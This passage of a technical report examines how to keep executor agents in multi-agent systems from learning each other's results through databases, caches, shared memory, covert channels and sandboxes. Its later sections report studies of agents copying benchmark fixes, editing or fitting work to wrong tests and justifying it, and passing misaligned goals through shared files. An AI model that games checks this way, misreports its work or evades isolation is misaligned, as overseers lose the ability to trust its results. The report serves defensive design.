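Even the rows that an executor needs may reveal other executors' work. Many tables have audit columns, which record who changed a row and when. If the row with the EUR 200,000 also has `updated_by: classifier` and `batch: q3-revenue`, the currency executor learns that another executor has worked on the same report. The planner can hide these columns from the executor and keep them for reviewers.

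An executor can detect activity in rows hidden from it because databases often number new rows automatically. If the currency executor saves one row as number 58 and its next as number 71, it can infer that others tried to save about twelve rows in between. This count includes failed attempts in PostgreSQL, which does not reuse the number of a cancelled insertion.

Error messages can confirm that a hidden row exists. If the executor tries to save a row labelled `usd_revenue` and the database rejects it as a duplicate, someone has already delivered that figure. PostgreSQL checks for duplicates even among rows that row-level security hides. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agent memory operations, avoids a similar problem in its review interface. When a request to change another agent's memory fails, the response gives the same uninformative reason whichever check the request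 failed. Making every error this uninformative would make it harder for agents to correct their own queries, because they use error messages to do so.

### Finding a hidden row by subtraction

An executor can also calculate a row that it may not read from totals that it may request. Say that the database holds these four results, two of them from the previous quarter:

| Stored result | Amount |
|---|---|
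| Q2 dollar revenue | $465,000 |
| Q2 euro revenue, converted | $210,000 |
| Q3 dollar revenue | $480,000 |
| Q3 euro revenue, converted | $220,000 |

The currency executor may read only its own row, the last one. It may also request totals, but only over three or more rows, so that no single answer gives away one figure. It requests the total of all four rows and gets $1,375,000. Then it requests the total of everything except Q3 dollar revenue and gets $895,000. Both queries follow the rule, and the difference is the forbidden $480,000. In general, for a hidden row r and any set S of other rows,

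value(r) = total(S and r) − total(S).

Raising the minimum to ten rows doesn't help if the table has at least eleven. Allowing only the total of the whole table blocks this pair of queries, but the executor can query the total before and after the classification executor delivers its result, and see it rise from $895,000 to $1,375,000.

Differential privacy addresses this by adding enough noise that including or removing one record barely changes the distribution of answers. This works well for statistics about large populations, but noise large enough to hide $480,000 would make a total of $1,375,000 useless for a revenue report. The currency executor doesn't need totals, so the planner can withdraw the executor's permission to request them.

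Facts can combine in this way without arithmetic. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduced MemJoin, a privacy benchmark of 288 synthetic cases in which a sensitive relation can be inferred only by combining records from several sessions. It tested whether agents with one of six memory systems would state the relation during an ordinary task that did not require it. The researchers concluded that what the records reveal together depends more on how they connect than on which individual facts they contain.

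Information-flow control is the only type of control Lahjouji and Colaco found that covers both this kind of combination and inference across sessions. It attaches a label to each value and passes the label on to everything computed from that value. In the revenue example, any total that includes the $480,000 would carry the same restriction, and the database would not return it to the currency executor. Restrictions accumulate, however, so one restricted row may make a useful summary unavailable.

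### What survives a fresh browser

An executor that takes over another's browser may find open tabs, browsing history, downloads and half-completed forms. It also gets cookies, small records that websites store in the browser, often to keep a user logged in. If the classification executor has logged in to the accounting application, the currency executor can open the same site and see everything available to that account. Starting each executor with a fresh browser profile removes these traces, and the main drawback is having to log in again.

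Logging in again can bring back much of the information, because the application stores it on its own server. Suppose the adding executor starts a draft of the revenue report, enters $480,000 and leaves. When the currency executor logs in to the same account from a new browser, the home page shows "Continue editing: Q3 revenue". Recent searches, notifications and lists of recently viewed documents can reappear in the same way. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) identified a possible channel of this kind in BrowserGym, a framework for testing web agents, whose connection to the WebArena test sites uses shared accounts, and warned that "separate browser contexts do not create separate application databases".

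Giving each executor its own account hides personal drafts and search histories, but not documents the whole team can open. Giving each executor a private copy of the application would hide those too, but it takes more work to set up and isn't possible for an outside service such as a bank's website. Separate accounts may need separate licences. For the currency executor, the simplest arrangement is a fresh browser that can open only the official exchange rates page, which requires no login.

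### Tools, connectors and caches

Agent frameworks usually put each available tool's name and description in the executor's prompt. If the currency executor has a tool called `submit_q3_revenue_report`, described as "compares the total with finance's figure", it learns the purpose of the system without calling the tool. Context isolation then fails even though the planner wrote a careful brief. A neutral name would help, but the executor only needs to look up rates, so a scoped permission could restrict it to a tool for doing so.

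Search tools often index everyone's work. Many represent each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and return the texts whose embeddings are closest to the query's. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns that such tools are especially prone to returning records outside an agent's authorised scope, because eligibility depends on similarity instead of an explicit policy. This is a particular problem for split tasks, since all the executors work on the same subject. A search for "Q3 euro revenue" is quite likely to find a note on Q3 dollar revenue. Hiding the text may not be enough, because the similarity scores can reveal whether a particular document is in the index, as Lahjouji and Colaco note.

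Connectors to ticket systems and chat tend to reveal the plan. A ticket for the currency conversion will normally link to a parent ticket for the whole report, which links to the other subtasks. People also discuss doubtful figures in the comments. The planner can copy the relevant instructions into the brief instead of giving the executor the connector. The executor then can't ask a colleague about an ambiguous date, so it needs a way to ask the planner.

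Caches can deliver one executor's results to another without either searching. A semantic cache stores the answer to a question and returns it to anyone who asks a similar enough question. A personal blog post, tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), explains how this can leak data between customers when one receives an answer that the model wrote using another's data. Similarly, the currency executor might ask a document service which Q3 amounts need converting and receive an answer prepared for the classification executor, with the dollar figures in it. The post recommends including the customer's ID in every cache key, so that only the same customer can retrieve the answer. Using an executor's ID instead would separate executors, but each would have to compute its own answers. The planner can still share a cache of public exchange rates, since the rates don't depend on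 who asks.

Tools can also carry settings from one executor to another. In an example from Wang (2026), *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, an agent registers a tool called `normalize_data` in a shared registry and sets it to write dates as year, month, day. A second agent calls the tool, expects month, day, year, and misreads the dates. The ordinary log records only a successful tool call.

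### Memory pooled across runs

Many agent systems save notes from one run and retrieve them in later ones, which is useful for a report the company produces every quarter. But if the classification executor saves a note about its $480,000 in shared memory, the memory system may insert that note into the currency executor's prompt because the two subtasks are similar. The currency executor would then read the note without having looked for it.

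A shared memory stays shared even when each agent has its own model call. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes LLaMAR, a system that controls several robots with either one model call for all of them or one for each. In both modes, every robot's model receives the task description, the lists of open and completed subtasks, and the combined memory.

Restricting retrieval by owner can prevent this. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) summarises MemLeak, a set of experiments with synthetic users in which searches of a pooled store returned other users' entries. Any one of three safeguards could block this path: giving each user a separate partition, filtering entries by their recorded owner, or checking the owner of each search result. MemLeak measured the disclosure of private data, but the same safeguards would apply to executors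 if the store recorded which executor wrote each note.

They depend on that record being correct, and software that summarises notes or extracts facts from them can lose it. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes an agent memory system that left the owner field empty when it extracted a fact from one agent's private note. An empty field meant the fact belonged to the whole system. The developers caught the error before it affected any outside user and fixed it with one line that copied the owner from the original note. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agent memory, gives the general rule that a shared write "must narrow or preserve scope, never silently widen it". A summary of the classification executor's work should therefore carry the same restrictions as the work itself.

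Shared memory also has benefits. In *PiSAs*, the benchmark of agents that exchange data between users, a hybrid memory with a shared store cut the number of messages between agents from 12.7 to 6.1 and raised the completeness of results from 58.9% to 65.5%. However, the rate at which private data was improperly exposed rose from 11.0% to 36.5%, mostly because of the shared store. With private memories alone, the rate was 10.1%. A planner with independent subtasks loses little by using private memories, but executors that must coordinate closely will probably need a shared store or more messages.

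### Messages in anything that two programs share

The planner can often grant an executor the ability to read traces separately from the ability to write them. The classification executor needs to write its figure to the results table but doesn't need to read the table. The adding executor needs to read two results and write one. Read-only access prevents an executor from leaving a note for the others in that table, though it may still learn something it shouldn't. An executor that can only write could leave a note but wouldn't see any replies.

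In practice, reading and writing are harder to separate, because reading often changes something too. Opening a document may update its "last viewed" date, and a search may add an entry to a cache. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to the program's owner. Denying the program access to the owner's files is not enough, because any state that one program can change and another can observe may carry a message, even if nobody built it for that purpose.

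One of his examples uses only file locks. Suppose the operating system refuses to open a file that another program already has open. The confined program opens a file to send a 1 and leaves it closed to send a 0. The owner's program reads the bit by checking whether it can open the same file. The programs use two more files to signal that a bit is ready and that it has been received. By repeating this, the confined program can send any amount of data, even though it only has permission to read the files.

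Executors have similar opportunities. If they share one key for the exchange-rate service, and each response includes the number of requests left that day, the classification executor could make twelve unnecessary requests to signal that its figure is $12,000 short. This would work only if the currency executor knew the code, so a plain-text message in an overlooked place is a more realistic concern. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which system prompts gave agents misaligned goals, and the agents could save those goals in persistent memory for a later agent to pursue. When the researchers disabled the memory interface, some agents passed the goals on through shared files instead.

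Lampson divided the possible channels into storage, such as files and locks; legitimate outputs, such as the bill that the program's owner receives; and covert channels, such as the program's effect on the speed of the computer. Forbidding the program to call any other program would close them all, but he considered this impractical. He proposed instead that system designers list the channels and block each one. The customer could calculate the bill from published prices, for example, so the program would have no control over what the bill contains. Where closing a covert channel would take too many resources, designers can limit how much information it carries.

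In a 1975 reply, summarised in lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to impose an unreasonable performance penalty. This suggests separating databases, drafts, caches and memories first, because doing so reduces efficiency relatively little and an executor can read a figure in them directly, whereas a request counter carries only a few bits and requires an agreed code.

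### Private data, corrupted results and knowledge of the task

Recent experiments on shared agent state mostly measure whether private data is exposed or whether material from one user or agent corrupts another's results. None of the experiments below measured whether an executor learns the overall task, which is a separate problem. A leaked medical record may reveal nothing about how a job is divided, and the expected total of $712,000 could spoil the revenue report even if it isn't private.

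*AgentLeak* is the largest of these privacy studies. It used 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, in which a coordinator delegated to other agents. Each scenario specified a set of sensitive fields and which of them the task required. The researchers counted a leak when a sensitive field that the task did not require appeared in a channel. Across 4,979 valid runs with five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leak rate was 68.8% for messages between agents, 46.7% for shared memory and 27.2% for final outputs. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent returned a harmless appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a verification agent.

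An unnecessary field counts toward these rates even if no outsider sees it and the receiving agent ignores it. A message that gives away the whole plan but contains no sensitive field would not be counted. AgentLeak can record seven channels, including tool calls, logs and files, but the large-scale results cover only the three above.

In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the exposure of private data separately from the damage it causes. They pooled 763 past logins of 99 simulated users in one memory store and gave agents tasks that required various apps. In the main configuration, another user's login was among the five retrieved notes for 84.7% of the required apps. This share ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 configurations, and only partitioning the store by user removed the exposure. Agents rarely used these logins, though. A DeepSeek model acted in another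 user's account in none of 60 runs with one wording of the notes and in three of 60 with another.

In a harder case, the researchers replaced the user's login for one app with another user's and presented the substitute as the user's record, without naming its owner. Each of the seven models tested used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. Some runs passed the task's official check despite acting in the wrong account, so this part of the study also measured corrupted results. Naming the owner in otherwise identical notes reduced misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1.

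Labeling an item with its owner's name is much less useful for keeping an executor ignorant. An agent that sees that a login belongs to someone else can refrain from using it, but a currency executor that reads "classification executor's result: $480,000" has already learned the figure, and the label also shows where it came from. For withholding facts, So and colleagues' result on partitioning is therefore more relevant than their result on names.

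Even for corrupted results, source labels don't always work. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied unintentional contamination, in which harmless interactions with one user affect an agent's work for another. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) gave agents every user's preferences, labelled by source, and told them to put the current user's first. In the reported examples, some agents still named parts of a program according to another user's rules, or applied someone else's preference for hot drinks or business-class flights. The same model judged each case three more times to confirm it, so it could have repeated its own mistakes.

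Wang measured how such contamination spreads by planting false facts, preferences, instructions or personas in the state that agents share. The contamination rate rose from 40% to 75% along a pipeline of four agents. The experiments covered 24 models, but many samples were small, and Wang withdrew several of the original significance tests. In a separate comparison of 6,000 runs, the persistent state changed the agents' behaviour by about 5% on average. The task success rate stayed between 74.4% and 74.7% with or without it, so outcome grading would not have revealed the change.

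## Whether executors use what they find

A file containing the expected total is harmless if the currency executor never opens it, or opens it but still converts at 1.10. The best evidence on whether agents act on such traces comes from coding benchmarks, because the builders of several accidentally left the answers where agents could find them.

### Fixes left in the repository

SWE-bench tests agents on bugs that the developers of public software projects have already fixed. The agent gets a description of the bug and the code as it stood before the fix, and its repair must pass hidden tests. In 2025 the benchmark's maintainers acknowledged that some of its containers also held later commits, including the fix, because the code meant to remove them had failed. They said this had affected only a tiny fraction of runs, mostly by recent models, but they had searched only quickly and had no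 automatic way to check older runs.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repairs the same defect in SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks. According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), the company Datacurve reviewed runs on the original SWE-Bench Pro and found that most models did not use the later history, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 used it in more than 12% of the reviewed runs.

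A 2026 audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found far more copying. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that an auditing agent read 731 SWE-Bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting, without seeing whether they had passed. The agent judged that Opus had retrieved the known fix instead of deriving it in 63% of the successful solutions. Opus found the fix on the public web in 57% of runs and in the repository's history in 9%.

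Cursor then replaced the history with a single commit and blocked the network except for a list of package registries. Opus fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Because Cursor made both changes at once, the scores don't show how much each contributed, and the network block may also have cut the agents off from documentation they had good reason to read. The results call for some caution because Cursor sells a model that competes with Opus, although it reported the larger fall for its own model.

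### Using a fix and needing it

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how often Opus needed the fix that it copied. If 63% of its successes were copies, then copying accounts for

0.63 × 87.1 ≈ 55 points

of the original score. But the score fell by only 14 points when Cursor closed off both sources. If the two figures describe comparable runs, Opus solved the other 41 points' worth of copied tasks without retrieval, or about three quarters of them.

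The estimate assumes that Opus didn't solve any tasks in the sealed run that it had failed in the open one. Even if it had solved all of these, which made up 12.9% of the tasks, it would still have solved about half of the copied tasks without the fix. Such reversals also seem uncommon. Dan and colleagues cite another repair of the benchmark in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes.

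Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) report figures that allow a similar estimate in *Shortcutting the Fix*. They ran three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual, once with the default instructions and once with an added instruction to find the solution independently. By default, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next solved the task with a shortcut in 72.1% of runs and without one in 17.5%. With the added instruction, these figures changed to 5.7% and 71.2%, and its total success rate fell from 89.6% to 76.9%. The increase in solutions without shortcuts, 53.7 percentage points, is again about three quarters of the share it had solved with shortcuts by default.

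In the most direct check, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of these tasks.

| Comparison | Solved by copying or another shortcut | Share of these solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro | About 55% of tasks | About 74%, estimated |
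| Ludwig and colleagues, three models on SWE-bench Multilingual | 36% to 72% of runs | 72% to 76%, estimated |
| Dan and colleagues, one model on SWE-Bench Pro | 351 tasks | 68%, counted |

Models may have remembered some of the solutions in the last column rather than looking them up or deriving them. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for certain tasks.

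The estimates suggest that isolating executors would reduce capability much less than the amount of copying implies. But even when an executor could have done the work itself, copying hides whether it followed the approved steps. Copying can also do more harm in a split task, because a copied bug fix is usually correct, while an exchange rate chosen to fit the total usually isn't.

### Searching when there is nothing to find

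Agents look for answers even after those answers have been removed. Ludwig and colleagues removed later commits from the repositories before their experiment, but a panel of three language models still detected attempted shortcuts in 61% to 90% of default runs with network access and 59% to 91% without it. The attempts included searching for newer copies of the code and writing out a fix remembered from training. Attempts were less successful without network access. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the share of runs with a successful shortcut fell from 79% to 34%. The panel agreed with human reviewers on 88% of attempts in a sample of that model's runs.

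Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, built an environment that contained no fix and had no network access, later commits or spare copies of the source code. Nine models each made three attempts at 20 tasks from large projects such as the Linux kernel. Nearly all of them searched for the fix anyway, mostly on the harder tasks and typically after an honest attempt had stalled. In one run, a DeepSeek model reasoned that it was in a benchmark and that the repository might still contain the answer, then gave up after its searches failed. Some of the counts are debatable because Gui's most severe category includes listing installed libraries, which an engineer might do for ordinary reasons.

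Opus 4.8 was the exception. Gui found no attempts to retrieve an answer in its 60 runs, although Cursor's auditor had found many in the same model. A difference in opportunity doesn't fully explain this, since Gui also counted failed attempts. The two studies used different tools and instructions, and Gui's agents could only read the code and propose a repair. Jain notes that attempts became more common when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. The newer Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs when Dan and colleagues left the network open. A builder therefore can't assume that a rate measured with one model and prompt will hold for a different model or prompt.

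Sometimes a trace prompts an agent to start searching. In one run that Jain describes, an agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019 using the copy of the program installed on the machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't occur. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and began looking for the solution. Similarly, a currency executor that starts in a folder called `2-of-3-convert-eur` might look for the other two parts, even if the folder name contains nothing that would help it distort its own part.

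The easiest remedy is to tell the agent not to look. The instruction that Ludwig and colleagues added cut attempted shortcuts to between 9% and 14% of runs, and it worked about as well with the network open as with it closed. They warn, however, that it can't replace a sandbox. Such an instruction can also leak information to an executor, since "do not read the other executors' results" reveals that other executors exist and have results. "Use only the files listed below" avoids this.

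### Fitting the work to a visible test

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) provide a closer parallel to the currency executor's false rate. In *ImpossibleBench*, they altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the correct count was 2 but the altered test expected 3. They told the agents to follow the written instructions, and to stop and report the problem if a test was wrong, so an agent could pass only by disregarding those directions.

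GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks adapted from SWE-bench when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short, single-file problems with one wrong expected value.

Zhong and colleagues then compared agents that could read and edit the tests, agents that could only read them, and agents that could not see them. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to near zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access restored performance on those tasks and prevented agents from editing the tests, which was how the Claude models mostly cheated. Agents could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected result. The researchers recommend hiding the tests or making them read-only where feasible.

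Read-only access wouldn't protect the revenue report, since the currency executor can choose an exchange rate to match the $712,000 total without editing the file. That executor can do its work without seeing the total, but a coding executor often needs to see the tests to know what its code should do.

Zhong and colleagues also let agents submit several times, with feedback on the failed tests. This raised the average honest score from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%. Giving agents a way to end the run and ask for a human reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. An executor's brief can easily include the same option. For example, it could allow the currency executor to return "my figure is $220,000, but it does not fit the total" if it has come across the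 total.

Some agents justified the wrong result. One task was to stop a program from using outdated names for two database settings, but the altered test required the program to prefer an outdated name over the current one when both were present. Opus 4.1 did what the test required and called it backward compatibility. Another Claude model, checking runs for cheating, accepted this explanation. A reviewer might likewise accept the explanation that 1.16 is the bank's retail rate with the fee included.

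Agents were more likely to cheat on the impossible version of a task if the original was easy, whereas Gui found more searching on hard tasks. One possible reason is that copying a fix saves the most work when the problem is hard, while an agent has to understand the code before it can make the code pass a wrong test. An executor that can easily convert euros may therefore still use a total it can see. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

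### What developers report from training

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to look for answers it can copy. If the reward depends only on passing hidden tests, a copied fix gets the same reward as one the model derived, and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely.

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes how Poolside, a company that trains coding models, discovered that a model in training was taking fixes from the repository history. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen by 20%, to about 64%, without similar gains on other benchmarks. After the team removed that history, the model looked for solutions on public code-hosting sites and then elsewhere on the web. In a version of the model that was especially prone to this behaviour, an instruction not to copy reduced it but did not end it.

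The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) similarly states that many new ways of obtaining fixes appeared in the later stages of reinforcement learning, despite existing protections. The developers improved their blocker and, after inspecting runs by hand, reported that the behaviour had effectively ended. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment that tracked such attempts during training in uncleaned environments by counting keywords in the model's commands. This measure is crude because engineers also have ordinary reasons to read a project's history.

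*Maco-RL* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning on a mixture of agent tasks, describes the case most like a shared workspace. Models copied the required code from leftover build files and from a parallel source directory. An executor in a common project folder could find another executor's work in the same kinds of places. The developers removed those files, along with any installed copies of the target projects and any history that revealed the fixes, and protected the test files from changes.

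These developers all assessed their own models, so their admissions that the behaviour occurred deserve more weight than their claims that it stopped. Gui argues that models learn the habit in training environments that leak answers and keep it when nothing leaks. The searches in the empty environment fit this explanation, but Gui didn't train any models to test it. Models might also search because their training data describes how people build benchmarks.

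### From a single agent to an executor

Most of this evidence concerns a single agent that works on a whole task and expects to be graded at the end. These studies did not test whether an executor with one subtask would read a trace and change its step in response, so applying their results to executors is an inference.

Several things support this. Builders use the same models to run executors, so executors have whatever habits those models acquired in training. The agents also searched the kinds of places where a shared workspace holds traces, including repository history, build folders and temporary files. In *ImpossibleBench*, they changed correct work to match a visible target despite instructions not to. Running agents separately also doesn't guarantee that they will stay separate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt,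 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service.

However, an executor often has less to gain from what it finds. A bug fix in the repository history is a complete answer, whereas the currency executor needs both the expected total and the $480,000 before it can work out a rate that passes. An executor may also have no visible test to satisfy, and a narrow subtask gives it fewer chances to get stuck and start searching. Agents also don't use everything they find. In the pooled-memory study *Whose Credential Is It?*, agents rarely used other users' logins unless the notes presented them as the current user's own. Almost all the evidence on copying comes from programming, where answers are easy to recognise and reuse.

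The inference is therefore strongest for a coding executor that has to pass a difficult test and can search a shared repository. A builder should expect that executor to use a fix or another executor's code if it finds either. The inference is weaker for a short currency conversion with no visible target, though adding the expected total to the directory would remove much of that difference.

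## Giving each subtask its own environment

A planner that expects executors to use whatever they find can limit what they are able to find. The options range from an instruction to stay within certain files to a separate virtual machine. With any of them, the planner has to decide what the environment contains when the executor starts and what else the executor can reach from inside it. Stronger barriers only block access to what is outside the environment, so a virtual machine won't hide the expected total of $712,000 from the currency executor if the figure is in that executor's home folder.

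### From an instruction to a virtual machine

An instruction such as "use only `input.json`" takes no time to set up, but the executor can still open everything else. Many such instructions restrict only writing. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had coding agents share one directory under a prompt that forbade them to modify each other's files. The same prompt told them to check whether another agent had already changed a file, which required looking at it.

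A git worktree keeps other executors' drafts out of the executor's own folder, but leaves their branches and the repository's history readable.

An export of chosen files also leaves out the history. But the executor can still open the original directory if it runs under the same user account and finds the path, so the planner also has to block access to that directory.

A container gives a subtask its own environment. The container is a group of processes that shares the host machine's operating-system kernel but has its own view of the files, running programs and network. From inside a container, the currency executor can see neither the host's `/tmp` folder nor the grader's command line. The planner can reopen these channels by mounting host folders, which makes them available inside the container. Mounting the whole project directory for convenience undoes most of the benefit. Even mounting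 only the folder the executor needs can reveal information, because on Linux the container's list of mounts usually includes the folder's path on the host, such as `/jobs/q3-revenue-report/convert-eur`.

Network access must be decided separately. By default, Docker attaches containers to a common network, so a program in one may be able to query a database in another. Docker can also start a container with no network. The agent program then calls the language model from outside the container and runs only the commands inside it. *VLM-in-Sandbox* (2026), which lets a model examine images by writing code, used containers with no network, read-only inputs and a private folder for each task. Creating, starting and removing a container took 0.82 seconds on average, or 2% of the 40 seconds that a task took. This excludes the time to prepare the container image, the stored set of files from which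 a container starts.

If an executor needs an outside service, the planner can permit only that service. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform where the AI company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. Each task has its own list of permitted services, so an agent may be able to download Python packages but not JavaScript ones. A permitted service can still contain traces of earlier work, and some agents on the platform used package services to look for existing versions of the code they were supposed to write.

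For very short steps, even a container can be slow. The 0.82 seconds needed for the container is about 16 times as long as a 50-millisecond Python call inside it. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a lighter tool that confines a single program with standard Linux features and doesn't require administrator rights. Its design goal is to start in under 10 milliseconds.

Each virtual machine runs its own kernel, whereas containers on the same host share one, so a kernel crash stops all of them, and an agent that exploits a kernel bug may be able to read files in other containers. Even without a bug, an agent in a container can usually see how busy the host is, which is one of Lampson's covert channels. A virtual machine closes most of these paths, but not those through folders or network services that the planner shares with it. Huang and colleagues use full virtual machines for tasks that need a complete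 operating system, such as Android, and microVMs (stripped-down virtual machines) for security work.

Memory is the main constraint. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine, though they present these as observed loads, not limits. Small machines run out of memory much sooner. *TenonAgent* (2026) tested microVMs on hosts with 8 to 16 GB of memory. When the system started them without regard to available memory, only 20% to 70% of attempts succeeded.

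For the currency conversion, a container without network access is probably enough. A virtual machine makes more sense for executors that run untrusted programs or look for security holes.

### Instructions compared with worktrees

Two studies from 2026 compared giving each coding agent in a team its own worktree with telling the agents not to interfere with each other. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (March 2026), Geng and Neubig introduced CAID, a system in which a manager model splits a programming task among several "engineers", each with its own worktree, and merges the code they commit. For comparison, Geng and Neubig also tested a version in which all the engineers shared one directory, and the manager assigned them separate files and warned them not to interfere with each other.

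The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two benchmarks. In Commit0-Lite, agents write the missing code for 16 Python libraries, and the score is the share of tests passed. In PaperBench, agents write code to reproduce a research paper, and another model grades the code.

Liu and colleagues, whose study appeared in May, used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the comparison below. They also tested their own system, STORM, in which all engineers work in one directory under supervision. STORM numbers the versions of each file and records which version each agent has read. It accepts a change only if

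version read = current version

for every file that the agent has read. Suppose the currency executor reads the rounding rule, and another executor changes that rule before the currency executor saves its result. STORM rejects the save and returns the current state of the files, so that the executor can try again.

| Study and benchmark | One agent | Team with instructions | Team with worktrees | STORM |
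|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and Neubig, Commit0-Lite | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% | Not tested |
| Geng and Neubig, PaperBench | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues, Commit0-Lite | 66.4% | 65.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, PaperBench | 68.7% | Not tested | 72.7% | 74.1% |

The studies may disagree less than they seem to. Commit0-Lite is the only benchmark on which both studies compared instructions with worktrees. Worktrees did 3.0 points better in one study and 1.6 points worse in the other. The benchmark has 16 libraries, so such differences could easily be chance. In two CAID runs on the same library, the pass rate was 8.7% and 34.3%, depending on which files the manager assigned. A difference that large in one library changes the benchmark average by 1.6 points.

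Worktrees had their largest advantage, 7.8 points, on PaperBench, where Liu and colleagues didn't test instructions. Geng and Neubig's explanation is that the manager can divide up a Commit0 library using its existing files and dependencies, but on PaperBench it has to infer the plan from the paper. Instructions to work separately are less effective when it's unclear where the parts of the task meet.

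The models and the handling of merges also differed. Sonnet 4.6 did much better alone than Sonnet 4.5, so a team may have had less to add. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results of worktrees to conflicts discovered only at the merge. In the libraries with the most links between files, worktrees scored 36.3% and STORM 70.9%. Each group also found its own system best, so both results warrant some caution.

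Worktrees added little to the cost of running a team. Multiplying Liu and colleagues' cost per point by the matching scores gives a total for all 16 libraries of about $66 for one agent, $185 for a team with instructions, $212 for a team with worktrees and $291 for STORM. Most of the increase from one agent to a team with worktrees therefore came from running a team. In Geng and Neubig's experiments, teams with worktrees needed slightly fewer model steps than teams with instructions.

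Both studies measured task success but not whether information stayed hidden. An engineer in a worktree could have read every other branch without changing how the researchers classified the run. STORM deliberately makes engineers' work visible to each other and instructs each engineer to leave a comment with its name and intent above any code it changes. In the revenue report, STORM would show the currency executor the $480,000 as soon as the classification executor saved it, so a planner can't withhold that figure while using STORM as designed. STORM's 18.7-point lead over worktrees on Commit0-Lite suggests that withholding information may substantially reduce task success when the parts depend closely on each other.

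### Copy-on-write storage and snapshots

Twenty environments don't have to take up twenty times the disk space. With copy-on-write storage, they all read from one stored base, and the system copies a piece of it only when an environment changes that piece. The changed copy goes into a layer that belongs to that environment alone. If the base has size B and executor i adds or changes dᵢ, then n environments take up about

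B + d₁ + … + dₙ instead of nB + d₁ + … + dₙ.

The amount copied varies by system. The layered file system in most containers normally copies a whole file before its first change, even if the executor edits only one line. Other systems copy small blocks.

DeepSeek's platform builds each environment by stacking layers for the operating system, the task's files and one or more sets of tools. Each agent writes only to a private layer on top. Because the layers are separate, a new version of a tool requires rebuilding one layer instead of every image that contains it. In a sample of container images averaging 4 to 12 GB, depending on the programming language, programs read only 4% to 13% of the data, so the platform fetches data only when a program needs it. In a test with 8,192 containers on ten machines, all tasks finished in about 35 minutes with on-demand fetching, compared with over an hour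 when each machine first downloaded complete images.

Copy-on-write keeps each environment's changes separate, but every environment can read the whole base. If the planner leaves `expected_total.json` in the base, all twenty executors can read it. They can also read anything left over from building the base. DeepSeek has agents prepare many of its environments, so Huang and colleagues build and run them under separate accounts, and remove leftovers before saving an environment to keep reference answers out of it.

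A snapshot saves an environment so that the planner can restore it later. To separate subtasks, the planner takes a snapshot of a clean environment before any executor runs, and starts each executor from it. A snapshot taken after the classification executor has finished would contain the $480,000, possibly in several places. Some snapshots also include the memory of running programs, so they can preserve a password or a logged-in session that isn't stored in any file.

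Guo, Chen and colleagues (*Planarian*, 2026) measured how much frequent snapshots slow agents down. Their system saves only what has changed since the previous snapshot. They replayed recorded agent runs and took a snapshot after every tool call. This added 1% to the completion time of system-administration tasks and less than 3% to that of build and configuration tasks. Saving everything each time added 20% and 59%, respectively. Restoring a clean snapshot once per subtask should add less time than taking one after every tool call, because it happens far less often.

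Planarian is designed to let an agent undo mistakes and try again, so it keeps the agent's conversation after a rollback and adds a summary of earlier attempts. Carrying over this history would defeat the purpose of separating subtasks, so a planner that restores a snapshot for a new executor must also start a new conversation.

### Why outside services can't simply be copied

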